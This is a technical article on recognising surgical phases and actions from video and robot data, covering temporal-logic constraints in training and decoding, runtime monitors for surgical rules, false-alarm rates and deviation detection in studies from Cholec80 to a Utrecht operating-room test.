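The Edit Score detects a jumbled sequence but does not reflect which mistakes are dangerous. If the true order is dissect, clip, cut, the prediction "dissect, clip, dissect, clip, cut" scores 60 because it contains two extra blocks. The prediction "dissect, cut" scores 67 because it lacks only one block. Yet only this second prediction has the surgeon cutting an unclipped duct, which breaks the rule (not cut) W clip, meaning no cutting before clipping.

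Much of the jumble in the predicted phases can be removed without rules about order. Liu and colleagues added a gate to SKiT that accumulates evidence for a new phase over successive frames and changes the label only when the total passes a threshold. They also put more weight on the first frames of each run of errors during training. Their fragmentation index adds up the share of wrong frames in each predicted block and divides by the number of true blocks, so many short, wrong blocks give a high value.

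| SKiT on Cholec80 | Accuracy | Edit Score | Fragmentation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 19.5 | 4.59 |
| With the gate | 92.2% | 62.0 | 0.78 |
| With the gate and the new training | 92.5% | 62.4 | 0.69 |

Accuracy barely changed, while the other two scores changed several-fold. *DSTED* similarly cut jitter on AutoLaparo from 15.6% to 4.1% by drawing on reliable earlier frames. Neither method prevents a long, confident error that puts phases in a forbidden order. Liu and colleagues also found that setting the gate's threshold too high can delay the detection of real phase changes or miss them.

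### Penalising violations during training

A network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss, a figure that is higher when its output is worse. Normally the loss measures only disagreement with human labels. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss for breaking rules.

The difficulty is that a formula is either true or false, which gives the network no hint that it is getting closer to obeying. Xu, Rawat and colleagues, in *Don't Pour Cereal into Coffee* (2022), solved this for cooking videos with a method they call differentiable temporal logic. Their network gives every action a score at every moment, and a positive score means that the action is happening. The operators of the formula then become arithmetic:

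- "Not" reverses the sign of a score.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" the larger.
- F takes the largest score from now to the end.
- W takes the smallest score of its first condition, up to the moment when the second condition becomes positive.

Here is the calculation for (not cut) W clip with four moments of invented scores.

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for *clip* | −2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
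| Score for *cut* | −3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Score for *not cut* | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

The clip score first becomes positive at moment 2. Up to then, the smallest score for *not cut* is −1, at moment 1, so the formula is false. The penalty for a formula with score x is log(1 + e^−x), which here is 1.31. If training lowers the cut score at moment 1 from 1 to −1, the formula's score rises to 1 and the penalty falls to 0.31. Xu and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the smallest and largest values so that the other moments also have some influence.

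Their ordering rule differs from (not cut) W clip in one important way, because it applies only if both actions occur in the video:

(F cut and F clip) → ((not cut) W clip)

A surgeon who cuts without ever clipping satisfies the ordering rule but would violate F cut → F clip, a separate type of rule in Xu and colleagues' work. A network could also satisfy the ordering rule by no longer detecting clips. The ordinary part of the loss discourages this, but only in videos where annotators marked a clip.

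Xu and colleagues extracted the rules from the annotations, keeping only those that always held. This gave 313 rules for a set of 50 salad videos and 2,145 for a larger set of breakfast videos. They tested three kinds of network.

| Gain from the rules, in points | Edit Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Salad videos | 1.0 to 7.1 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Breakfast videos | 0.5 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

All the results improved, but five of the six accuracy gains are smaller than their reported uncertainty. Using more rules did not always increase the gain. On the salad videos, one network gained 2.1 points of accuracy from a single type of rule, which forbids actions after a certain event, but only 1.3 from all types together. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the approximations, which become less exact as the formula grows.

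Rules can also have different strengths. In *Sequential Prediction with Logic Constraints for Surgical Robotic Activity Recognition*, Rahman, Voyles and colleagues used rules such as "if the two arms are approaching each other and one holds a tool, the robot is probably passing it across". A program learnt a weight for each rule from labelled data, so breaking a rule made a label less probable without ruling it out. The rules raised accuracy on data from a real robot from 68% to 72%, with only 1,405 of 18,734 frames used for training. Rules from experts can partly make up for a shortage of labelled video.

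Tayupo, Huaulmé and colleagues (2026), in *Please follow the rules*, used temporal logic in training a recogniser for hysterectomy phases. Baxter and Jannin, who co-wrote that paper, cite it as evidence that networks don't always learn such rules perfectly. They add that a network flexible enough to solve the recognition problem is also flexible enough to find ways around a penalty for breaking the rules. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished recogniser can still label the phases of a new operation in a forbidden order.

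### Forbidding violations when labels are chosen

A hard constraint applies at the last step, when the program turns the recogniser's probabilities into labels. The usual method, argmax, takes the most probable label at each moment, regardless of the labels before and after it. Max-product decoding instead looks for the most probable complete sequence of labels that the rules allow.

Take the same three labels, with the same two permitted changes and the requirement that the operation start with *dissect*. The recogniser gives these probabilities over four moments:

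| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissect | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clip | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cut | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Argmax gives "dissect, cut, clip, cut", which breaks the rules twice. Max-product decoding processes the moments in order. At each moment, it records the score of the best legal sequence ending in each label, and the label that came before.

| Best legal sequence ending in | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
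|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissect | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| Clip | 0 | 0.16 | 0.144 | 0.0288 |
| Cut | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.1008 |

For example, *clip* at moment 3 can follow *dissect* (0.24) or *clip* (0.16). The program multiplies the larger score by 0.6, the probability of a clip at moment 3, to get 0.144. *Cut* at moment 2 scores 0 because no legal sequence can reach it so soon. The program then picks the highest score in the last column, 0.1008, and follows the remembered labels back to the start, which gives "dissect, dissect, clip, cut".

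This method guarantees a legal sequence, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the video. But each label depends on probabilities from later in the video, so the method in this form suits finished recordings. During an operation, a program would have to choose each label without those later probabilities.

*Neural Finite-State Machines for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that learns a table of how likely each phase is to lead to each of the others, without forbidding any transition. The network recalculates the table as the operation goes on and uses it to forecast the phases of coming frames. When a frame arrives, the program multiplies the direct prediction by the average of the earlier forecasts and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

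Suppose the forecast for moment 2 above is 0.7 for *dissect*, 0.2 for *clip* and 0.1 for *cut*. Multiplying these by the recogniser's probabilities and rescaling gives *dissect* 70% and *cut* only 17%, so the stray cut disappears, as it did with max-product decoding. If the recogniser instead gives *cut* 99%, *dissect* 0.6% and *clip* 0.4%, the combined probability of a cut is 95%, and the program reports it. Strong evidence can overcome the forecast because the table never contains an exact zero.

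Ding and colleagues added their module to the recogniser Surgformer. Accuracy stayed at 92.3% on Cholec80 but rose from 86.1% to 86.6% on AutoLaparo and from 85.9% to 86.8% on BernBypass70, a set of 70 longer gastric bypass operations. Precision on the bypass videos rose more, from 66.1% to 69.9%. They think accuracy did not improve on Cholec80 because the dataset is relatively easy, and a few frames are usually enough to recognise the phase.

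### The simulated hysterectomies

Baxter and Jannin tested hard constraints in simulated operations, using a simplified model of robot-assisted hysterectomy based on the consensus of the surgeons' panel. In the model, after preparation, the surgeon gains access to one side of the uterus and frees the ovary and tube there (the adnexal dissection), then does the same on the other side. The surgeon then dissects in front of the uterus, removes it, and closes. Half the simulated surgeons started on the left and half on the right.

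Baxter and Jannin generated 200 artificial operations, taking phase durations from four real hysterectomies that one surgeon had annotated. Instead of video, they gave each moment 16 numbers drawn at random from a distribution for its phase. They made the distributions of similar phases overlap, smoothed the numbers over time and added noise. They trained small networks on 100 operations, tested them on the other 100, and repeated the whole experiment 25 times.

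Baxter and Jannin trained one network in the ordinary way and a second, with the same starting values and training data, with the rules built into its final layer. They then chose the labels of both in three ways: by argmax, by max-product decoding with the general model, and by max-product decoding with the true order of phases for each operation. The table gives average results. A repetition error means a phase appears in more than one block.

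| How the labels were chosen | Trained without rules: accuracy | Ordering errors | Repetition errors | Trained with rules: accuracy | Ordering errors | Repetition errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 55.4% | 9.7 | 7.3 | 48.6% | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| General model | 62.9% | 0 | 0.5 | 61.3% | 0 | 2.2 |
| True order | 64.5% | 0 | 0 | 67.6% | 0 | 0 |

With the general model, accuracy rose by 7.5 points for the network trained without rules and by 12.7 for the one trained with them. The summary's figure of "approximately 10%" is close to the average of the two. Ordering errors necessarily fell to zero, because the decoder can't produce them. The general model did not forbid repetition, but forcing the blocks into a sensible order also removed most of the repeated ones.

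Training with the rules made the raw output worse. Baxter and Jannin suggest that the network did not learn the order because the final layer already enforced it. The rules worked about as well when added after training, so developers could attach them to a large, ready-made video model without retraining it.

The approach in the last row could be used after an operation. Someone would list the phases in the order they happened, and a program would find the boundaries. This would preserve any departure from the usual order that the person had listed. Baxter and Jannin say that the extra information did not improve accuracy further, but their table marks both increases as statistically significant.

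All these results come from operations that the researchers simulated with the same model they used for the rules. No simulated operation broke the rules, so enforcing them could only remove mistakes. Baxter and Jannin acknowledge this and describe the simulation as verification of the method rather than validation. Some real operations would fall outside the model, and the decoder would have to mislabel them. The simulated recogniser was also far less accurate than those trained on real video, which left more room for improvement. Even with no ordering errors, it gave the wrong phase more than a third of the time.

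### An operation with one side missing

Baxter and Jannin derive 20 rules from their model. Six only define groups of phases. For example, access to the left side is a "left-side phase", and left-side phases are "lateral phases". The other 14 specify the first and last phases and which phases must come directly before or after others.

A prediction can leave out the whole right side of the operation and still satisfy all 20:

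*preparation, left access, left adnexal dissection, anterior dissection, removal of the uterus, closing*

The sequence starts and ends correctly. The rules about the left side hold because the dissection comes directly after gaining access. The two ordering rules about the right side apply only if a right-side phase appears, and none does, so they hold too. The remaining rules require preparation before the lateral phases, anterior dissection after them, and then removal and closing. The left side alone counts as a block of lateral phases, so the missing right side does not break these rules.

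The rules have to allow anterior dissection directly after the left side, because that order is correct when the surgeon has done the right side first. A check that uses only two neighbouring labels can't detect whether the right side was done earlier, a limit that Baxter and Jannin note. A rule that a phase must occur somewhere doesn't concern any particular pair of moments, so they suggest leaving such rules to the training penalty, which enforces them less strictly.

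The limit comes from using labels alone, and more memory would remove it. The decoder could choose among pairs of a label and a record of which sides are finished, and allow anterior dissection only when both are finished. Max-product decoding works the same way on such pairs. If the surgeon may inspect the clips before cutting, the rule (not cut) W clip also needs a record, for the same reason that a process map can't reliably express it. The current state of the rule's three-state machine serves as that record.

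This makes the search larger. To forbid every repeated phase, the program would have to track which of the model's eight phases had already ended, which can mean up to 256 combinations. Baxter and Jannin looked at adding this rule directly by linking distant moments, but their algorithms guarantee an exact answer only when there are no loops, and these links create them.

### Ordering errors as hallucinations

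Baxter and Jannin propose calling a recogniser's error a hallucination if it breaks the basic ordering rules of the procedure. Their comparison is a program that outlines brain tumours and scores 90% for overlap with the correct outlines. The missing 10% could be slightly wrong edges, which hardly matter, or extra tumours that don't exist. In surgical video, marking a phase boundary a few seconds late would be an ordinary error, while reporting dissection after closing would be a hallucination. A regulator could then ask for separate figures for ordinary errors and hallucinations.

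The distinction is useful, but its accuracy depends on the list of rules. Baxter and Jannin say that their model is oversimplified, because surgeons can do parts of the anterior dissection before or between the two adnexal dissections. If a surgeon finishes the left side, starts the anterior dissection and then turns to the right side, the right-side block comes directly after anterior dissection, which breaks the rule that preparation must come directly before any lateral block. Even if a recogniser labelled every moment correctly, its output would be classed as a hallucination, while the prediction without a right side would not be, even if the surgeon had spent half an hour there.

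A descriptive model that covers more of the variation would reduce the first problem, but it would also exclude fewer false sequences.

### Real departures forced into a legal order

The main objection to hard constraints is that surgeons sometimes do break the rules, and recognisers are built partly to detect when this happens. *Temporal Memory Relation Network for Workflow Recognition from Surgical Video* (2021) lists early warning of deviations and anomalies among the technology's purposes, and *Reducing prediction volatility in the surgical workflow recognition of endoscopic pituitary surgery* mentions unexpected variations and rare cases. According to Özkurt and colleagues, doing steps in the wrong order is a frequent error in gallbladder removal, especially among less experienced surgeons.

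A recogniser that can only produce legal sequences will never report such an error. In the example with four moments, the recogniser gave the early cut a probability of 50%, and the decoder replaced it with *dissect*. If the probability were 99%, with 0.6% for *dissect* and 0.4% for *clip*, the decoder would still give "dissect, dissect, clip, cut". It would replace the early cut at any probability below 100%.

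The result is even worse if the surgeon never clips the duct. Every legal sequence that contains a cut also contains an earlier clip, so once the decoder labels a cut, it must also label an earlier clip that never happened. A monitor that checks these labels against (not cut) W clip will pass every operation, because the check only confirms that the decoder works.

The loss barely changes accuracy because real departures are rare. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical operations. In five of them, the surgeon actually cuts early.

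| | Unconstrained recogniser | Constrained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Real early cuts reported | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| False reports in the other 995 operations | 100 | 0 |
| Operations with the right verdict | 899 | 995 |

The constrained recogniser is right in 99.5% of operations but useless for finding early cuts. A test set of 40 videos, the usual number for Cholec80, might contain no early cuts, so the constraint would seem to have no drawback. But the unconstrained recogniser is also a poor warning system, because only 4 of its 104 reports of early cuts are true.

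Softer methods have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A network trained with penalties learns that early cuts are unlikely, so it will need clearer images to report one. Liu and colleagues' gate doesn't favour any order, but it may miss very short events, such as a quick cut with scissors.

How many of a surgeon's departures a constraint hides depends on the kind of rule it enforces. Baxter and Jannin distinguish physical rules (each hand can hold at most one tool), logical rules (the surgeon must separate a tumour from healthy tissue before removing it) and procedural rules about what is best. A surgeon can't break a physical rule, so enforcing one hides no departure. "Clip before cut" is procedural, since a surgeon can physically cut an unclipped duct. It would be sensible to enforce physical rules in the recogniser and check procedural ones in the monitor. This would lose some of the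 accuracy gained from constraints, because many of the rules that improve phase labels are procedural.

### Keeping an unconstrained output alongside

Another reply to the objection is to keep both outputs. The constrained labels could go into an operative report or a training video, where a clean sequence is more useful, and the monitor could use the unconstrained ones. The original probabilities are available before decoding, so keeping both takes little extra computation.

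A program can also compare the two outputs by dividing the probability of the best sequence overall by that of the best legal one. In the four-moment example, this ratio is about 1.7 when the recogniser gives the early cut a probability of 50%, and 165 when it gives 99%. The legal sequence is the same in both cases, but a higher ratio means the decoder had to override more evidence to reach it. A high ratio could prompt someone to look at the video.

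A high ratio would not show that the surgeon had departed from the rules, because a confident recognition error also produces one. Long errors are especially misleading because the ratio is multiplied across frames. If a recogniser mistakes dissection for cutting over 20 successive frames, and favours cutting by only two to one in each, the ratio comes to more than a million. The frames look almost alike, so they add much less independent evidence than the multiplication suggests. A developer would have to set the threshold using real recordings, including some in which the surgeon departs from the rules.

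The simulation gives an idea of how many false reports to expect. The unconstrained labels contained 9.7 ordering errors on average, all of them false because every simulated surgeon obeyed the rules. Smoothing would remove many of the short ones. The network trained without rules should also be used, since training with rules raised the average number of errors in the raw output to 11.8.

Baxter and Jannin's simulation contains no real departures, so it can't show how many the second output would catch. Their code is public, so a researcher could add operations with two phases swapped, or with a cut before any clip, and count how many of these departures appear in each output. Detecting an omitted right side would first require a new rule, because the existing 20 allow that sequence. Without one, the constrained and unconstrained labels could agree perfectly, and comparing them would raise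 no alarm.

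## Warning of rule violations during an operation

A run-time monitor reads labels while the surgeon is still operating, so it has to check rules against an incomplete trace. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) uses three verdicts. A rule is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy it, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet known" otherwise.

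A warning helps a surgeon only if it arrives in time and is usually right. When it arrives depends largely on the form of the rule, and how often it is right depends mostly on the recogniser.

### From formula to monitor

A program can build a monitor from the finite-state machine for the formula. For each state, it finds every state that the rest of the operation could lead to, including the present one in case the operation ends now. The verdict is "satisfied" if all of these states are accepting, "violated" if none are, and "not yet known" if only some are.

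In the machine for (not cut) W clip, Waiting can still lead to either Cleared or Broken, so its verdict is "not yet known". Cleared and Broken are permanent, so their verdicts are "satisfied" and "violated". The program stores each verdict with its state, so during the operation it only has to look up the next state for each frame and read the verdict.

Bauer and colleagues work with infinite traces, which have no last state. They construct a monitor with the fewest possible states that gives each definite verdict as early as possible. In the worst case, the size of such a monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025). Most surgical rules need only a few states, but a monitor without a clock must count frames to check a time limit, and a limit of 60 seconds at 25 frames per second needs about 1,500 states.

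A monitor that reports violations as early as possible can report one before anyone has done anything wrong. Suppose one rule requires the surgeon to clip the duct at some point, F clip, and another forbids clipping a wide duct, G(wide → G(not clip)). If the duct turns out to be wide before the surgeon has placed a clip, nothing the surgeon does next can satisfy both rules. A monitor that checks the rules together reports a violation immediately, while two separate monitors would report nothing until the surgeon clipped the duct or the operation ended. The early report is correct, but it exposes a conflict between the rules that someone should have resolved before the operation.

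Some monitors divide "not yet known" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", depending on whether the rule would hold if the operation ended now. In the Waiting state, (not cut) W clip is currently satisfied, while (not cut) U clip is currently violated. The rule F bagged is currently violated during most of any normal operation, so a warning system should ignore that verdict until the operation ends.

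### Prohibitions, obligations and deadlines

The form of a rule determines when a definite verdict is possible.

| Rule | Earliest "violated" | Earliest "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| G(not p): p never happens | When p happens | At the end |
| (not cut) W clip: no cutting before clipping | At a cut with no earlier clip | At the first clip |
| F bagged: the gallbladder ends up in the bag | At the end | When it is in the bag |
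| G(bleeding → F controlled): the surgeon controls every bleed | At the end | At the end |
| The same rule with a limit of 60 seconds | 60 seconds after a moment of bleeding, if control has not followed | At the end |

A monitor can detect a prohibited action as it happens. This is early enough if the surgeon can still reverse the action, for example by switching off a hot instrument that has left the camera view, but too late for a cut. To warn before the scissors close, the monitor needs a rule that forbids an earlier event, such as bringing the scissors to an unclipped duct. That rule would also trigger a warning when the surgeon only uses the scissors to push tissue aside.

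Gogoladze and colleagues describe the same difficulty for the distance between an instrument and the aorta. A warning at zero distance is correct but useless, while one at one centimetre would often be wrong because the surgeon may need to work closer than that. They suggest that a good rule would also depend on the phase of the operation and the instrument's speed and direction.

If a rule requires an action but sets no deadline, a monitor cannot establish during the operation that the rule has been violated. For example, G(bleeding → F controlled) requires any bleeding to be controlled eventually. If a vessel has been bleeding for ten minutes, the surgeon could still control it, so the rule is not yet definitely violated. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the verdict for such rules with a prediction and a confidence score. The method guarantees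 that the prediction eventually becomes correct and stays correct, with growing confidence. However, it sets no limit on how long this takes, so the prediction may still be wrong when an operation ends after a few hours.

Adding a deadline to the obligation makes it a rule that can be violated during the operation. Bauer and colleagues also construct monitors for a timed version of LTL, which can express such deadlines. Surgeons have to set the deadline in seconds, and it should be shorter than the time after which the patient comes to harm, because the monitor warns only once the deadline has passed. The monitor also needs a reliable signal that the operation has ended. The camera's removal is not enough, since the surgeon may only have taken it out to clean it.

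### Instrument rules for gallbladder removal

*Automated Surgical Procedure Assistance Framework Using Deep Learning and Formal Runtime Monitoring* (Gupta, Shankar and Pinisetty, in the conference volume *Runtime Verification*, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. It combines an instrument detector with a monitor for rules about gallbladder removal.

The detector is Faster R-CNN, a neural network that proposes regions of an image that may contain an object, then classifies each region. Gupta and colleagues trained it on 2,248 frames from a modified version of Cholec80, in which experts had drawn boxes around seven kinds of instrument. For each video frame, the detector passes seven yes-or-no values to the monitor, one for each kind of instrument.

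The team wrote its rules as automata with clocks instead of LTL formulas, and a program generated the monitor's code from them. The paper has two example rules:

- The surgeon does not use the irrigator, which rinses the field, after the specimen bag.
- The surgeon does not use the bipolar instrument, which seals tissue with an electric current, for more than 20 time units without a break.

The detector had an average precision of 88.2% and an accuracy of 95.8% on five recorded videos of 30 to 70 minutes, running at about five frames per second. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks because, when one of the seven instruments is in view, a detector that finds nothing still gets six of the seven values right, or 86%. The paper doesn't report how many violations the monitor found or how many of them were real, so the tests show that the parts work together on recorded video but don't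 show whether the warnings are correct.

The monitor for the irrigator rule reports a violation when an irrigator is detected after a specimen bag. If the bag is falsely detected early in the operation, the monitor will therefore report the next ordinary use of the irrigator as a violation. The monitor resets after each violation, which prevents a continuous alarm. But resetting also erases the record of the bag, so the monitor will not report a second use of the irrigator until the bag is detected again.

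The rule against using the irrigator after the bag is also questionable. Gupta and colleagues suggest that doing so may indicate carelessness, but a surgeon may have good reason to rinse away blood or bile once the gallbladder is in the bag.

The bipolar rule has the opposite weakness, because the clock restarts whenever the detector loses the instrument for a single frame. Suppose a time unit is one second, so that 20 units contain 100 frames. If the detector misses the instrument in 2% of frames, independently, it has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of finding the instrument in all 100. The monitor would then miss most violations that last only slightly longer than 20 seconds. Allowing gaps of a few frames would fix this but could join two separate uses into one.

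### Motion data from a research robot

The Utrecht team began in 2024 with motion data from a research kit built from first-generation da Vinci robots, which hospitals no longer use. Someone sewed two stitches with the robot while a program recorded the instrument tips' current position, previous position and speed at each reading. Gogoladze and colleagues report no figures for the monitor's detection accuracy.

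The study's main contribution is a set of formulas for movements, which show how hard it is to define a movement precisely. In the table, *fast* and *slow* mean a speed above or below a set limit.

| Intended warning | Rule in the paper | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon hesitates | G(not(fast and X slow and X X fast)) | A slow spell of two or more readings breaks no rule |
| The surgeon has stopped | No m successive readings may have identical coordinates | Tremor or sensor noise changes the coordinates slightly, so the monitor may not detect a stop |
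| The surgeon stitches in the wrong direction | forward U knot_tied | A pause is a violation, because the tip must move forward at every reading |

The hesitation rule detects only a dip in speed that lasts exactly one reading. At any realistic sampling rate, a half-second slowdown spans several readings, so the rule would not flag it. A rule that set a minimum and maximum duration for the slowdown would be closer to the meaning of "hesitant".

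Limits on speed also differ between surgeons. Gogoladze and colleagues point out that a movement too aggressive for one surgeon may be normal for another who is very experienced and successful. They plan to learn each surgeon's normal movements from recordings and monitor for departures from them, but this would give no warning of a surgeon's bad habits.

Motion data can also show whether an instrument is in view. In the simplest case, where the camera looks straight along one axis, *Monitoring robot-assisted surgery using kinematics* (Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) requires the other two coordinates of the instrument's tip to stay within a rectangle. The team used this rule in the operating room, but with video instead of coordinates because the manufacturer withholds the sensor data.

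### Fifteen minutes in an operating room

For the 2025 test, Gogoladze and colleagues connected a computer to a da Vinci robot at the University Medical Center Utrecht. A neural network marked which pixels belonged to the hook, the forceps, the suction and irrigation tool, and the vessel sealer. The program counted an instrument as in view if more than 50 pixels belonged to it. NuRV, an existing monitoring tool, then checked the rule G(inCameraView), which requires all four instruments to be in view at every moment.

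The team had trained the network on 879 annotated frames from operations on the oesophagus, but because of the hospital's schedule, the test took place during an operation for stomach cancer. The operation lasted more than two hours, and the monitor ran for 15 minutes at 25 frames per second. The surgeon received no warnings, because the team wanted to test only whether monitoring was feasible.

The system was fast enough to keep up with the video. A new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds, and the system took 31.25 milliseconds per frame on average and 36 at most. NuRV took no more than 6.1 milliseconds of that. The neural network accounted for most of the remaining time, which Gogoladze and colleagues expect a better graphics card to shorten.

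The team reports that the operation often violated the rule, partly because the network missed instruments. An expert labelled 30 sampled frames to measure the network's errors. The table rearranges the published counts.

| | Hook | Forceps | Suction and irrigation | Vessel sealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with the instrument in view | 20 | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| Of these, missed by the network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
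| Frames without the instrument | 10 | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| Of these, labelled as containing it | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The forceps were absent from 19 of the 30 frames, so even a perfect detector would have reported a violation in at least 63% of them. On average, only two of the four instruments were in view. Gogoladze and colleagues call the rule a clinically relevant safety requirement, but a surgeon who doesn't need the forceps at the moment may have put them aside or taken them out of the patient.

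An instrument endangers the patient when it is inside the body, moving or switched on, and out of view. A better rule would be G(forceps_active → forceps_in_view), but a camera can't show whether an instrument outside its view is active, so the monitor would need data from the robot. With video alone, it could report when an instrument leaves the picture and doesn't return within a few seconds, but it would also do so each time the surgeon deliberately withdrew one.

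The monitor reports a false violation if the network misses an instrument that is in view, and it can overlook a real violation if the network labels an instrument that isn't there. The paper confuses these two errors in a footnote about the suction tool, where it gives low precision as a possible cause of too many false warnings. The precision is low because the network labelled the tool in 6 of the 18 frames without it, which would hide violations. The 2 misses in 12 frames would cause false warnings.

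Thirty frames are also too few to show that an error is rare. The network detected the hook in all 20 frames that contained it, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

The test barely exercised the temporal logic because the rule concerns only the current frame. A program without temporal logic could check each frame for four instruments. G(inCameraView) is permanently violated after the first frame without all four, so a monitor can report repeated violations only if it restarts after each one. A precedence rule such as "clip before cut" would also have tested the monitor's memory, but it would have required an action recogniser.

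### How many false reports a minute

Suppose the surgeon never breaks a rule, but recogniser errors produce a false violation in 1% of frames, independently of each other. At 25 frames per second, or 1,500 a minute, the monitor would make about 15 false reports a minute, or about 225 during the 15-minute Utrecht test.

An obvious remedy is to report a violation only when it appears in several frames in a row. If the monitor requires k frames and reports each unbroken run once, the expected number of false reports per minute is

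1,500 × 0.99 × 0.01^k

The factor 0.99 is the probability that the frame before the run was correct.

| Frames required in a row | False reports | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 a minute | none |
| 2 | one every 7 minutes | 40 ms |
| 3 | one every 11 hours | 80 ms |
| 5 | one every 13 years | 160 ms |

On these assumptions, a delay too short for a surgeon to notice removes almost all false reports. But the delay also makes real violations harder to report. An event that appears in fewer than k frames never triggers a warning, and a quick cut with the scissors could be that short. The recogniser may also miss single frames of a longer event. If it recognises a real violation in 90% of frames, it takes about 7 frames on average, or 0.3 seconds, to recognise it in five frames in a row. Twenty-five in a row take about 129 frames, which is more than five seconds, compared with one second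 if no frames were missed. Requiring 20 of the last 25 frames would avoid most of this extra delay.

The larger problem is that errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because whatever caused the recogniser's error is usually still there 40 milliseconds later. An error rate of 1% amounts to 75 wrong frames in five minutes. If smoke hides an instrument for three seconds, all 75 may be consecutive. Requiring 25 consecutive frames before reporting a violation would then still give a false report every five minutes, and only a delay of more than three seconds would prevent it.

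Gogoladze and colleagues suspect that their network made some errors because it was trained on a different operation. Such errors are likely to recur whenever the same anatomy or instrument comes into view. A developer choosing k therefore needs to know how long the recogniser's errors last, which can't be determined from the error rate per frame.

For a rule with memory, the program has to filter the labels before they reach the machine. One frame wrongly labelled *cut* before the first clip puts the machine for (not cut) W clip in the Broken state permanently, so waiting for 25 "violated" verdicts only delays the false report by a second. Filtering the labels also protects against a single false *clip*. But if the filter removes a real clip that was visible only briefly, the monitor will report the correct cut that follows as a violation.

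Nobody has yet established how many false reports surgeons would accept from such a monitor. Gogoladze and colleagues consider their network good enough for the rule they tested, but say this limit needs further study, since too many false reports could lead surgeons to ignore real warnings.

### Deviations from the usual course

A program can also look for problems without explicit rules, by comparing an operation with the usual course of similar ones. *Offline identification of surgical deviations in laparoscopic rectopexy* (Huaulmé et al., 2019) did this for 11 recorded operations in which one surgeon fixed a prolapsed rectum back in place. The recordings contained 16 bleeding events.

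One observer labelled each activity of the surgeon's dominant hand with a verb, an instrument and a target. A program then stretched the sequences so that corresponding activities lined up. The standard process consisted of the most frequent activity at each point. Two surgeons could not tell computed processes like this from real operations.

Any difference from the standard counts as a deviation. A deviation that coincides with a bleed is an "event deviation". Any other is a "context deviation", which may reflect the patient's anatomy or an interruption in the room. A statistical model was trained to assign these labels on ten operations and tested on the eleventh, and this was repeated until each operation had been the test. The table gives the results at eight samples per second, with 95% confidence intervals.

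| | Share of the time | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deviation | 68% | 96–99% | 96–99% |
| Context deviation | 26% | 54–90% | 78–94% |
| Event deviation | 6% | 33–83% | 10–57% |

Overall accuracy was between 85% and 93%, but much of this follows from the task setup. The model receives the distance between the operation and the standard process as an input, and "no deviation" is defined as a distance of zero, so the input already shows whether there is a deviation. Separating bleeding from harmless variation is harder, and average precision for this stayed below 40% at every sampling rate. More than 98% of the cases wrongly classified as event deviations were context deviations.

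Huaulmé and colleagues argue that missing an event is worse than a false detection. They also suggest that some false detections may come from situations that would have led to a bleed if the surgeon had not corrected them. If so, a warning might have been welcome, but they have not tested this explanation.

Operations departed from the standard about a third of the time, even though one surgeon performed them all. A system that warned of every deviation would give too many warnings to be tolerable. With several surgeons, deviations would reflect their different habits as well as differences between patients. A rule-based system avoids this by warning only about the few departures that matter, but it misses any danger that nobody thought to write a rule for.

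The method also works only after the operation, because the alignment uses the finished recording. Huaulmé and colleagues say that real-time use would need a way to align an operation in progress and a reliable automatic recogniser to replace the human observer. The recogniser's errors would add to those of the model.

### Monitoring with uncertain observations

The monitors described so far treat every label as correct. Computer scientists have also studied monitors that receive incomplete or faulty information, though mostly outside surgery. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a monitor that observes only some of the propositions. It may return a definite verdict only if every course of events consistent with its observations leads to that verdict.

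Whether such a monitor can infer a hidden event depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a vessel starts to bleed behind an organ, out of the camera's view. If the blood always reaches the visible area in the end, and nothing else looks like it, the monitor can eventually infer the bleed. But the warning can come arbitrarily late if there is no limit on how long the blood takes to appear. One of Bollig's abstract examples has this structure. In another, no monitor can detect the hidden event because it never changes what the observer sees. In surgery, this could happen when tissue covers a piece of gauze.

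Observations can also be faulty. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for reasoning about four kinds of fault: a state in the trace may be repeated, lost, replaced by a different one, or swapped with its neighbour. Researchers in this field ask which rules are immune to which faults, and the table applies this question to three surgical rules and one fault.

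| Fault | F bagged | (not cut) W clip | G(view → X clip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated frame | No effect | No effect | Can change the verdict |
| Two neighbouring frames swapped | No effect | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict |
| Lost frame | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict |
| Frame with wrong labels | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict |

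Swapping two frames can't affect F bagged, because it doesn't depend on their order. Repeating a frame affects only the rule with X. If "view, clip" becomes "view, view, clip", the first *view* no longer has a clip directly after it. This is another reason to avoid X in rules for video. Wrong labels, the most common fault of a recogniser, can affect all three rules, so even a robust formula needs a good recogniser.

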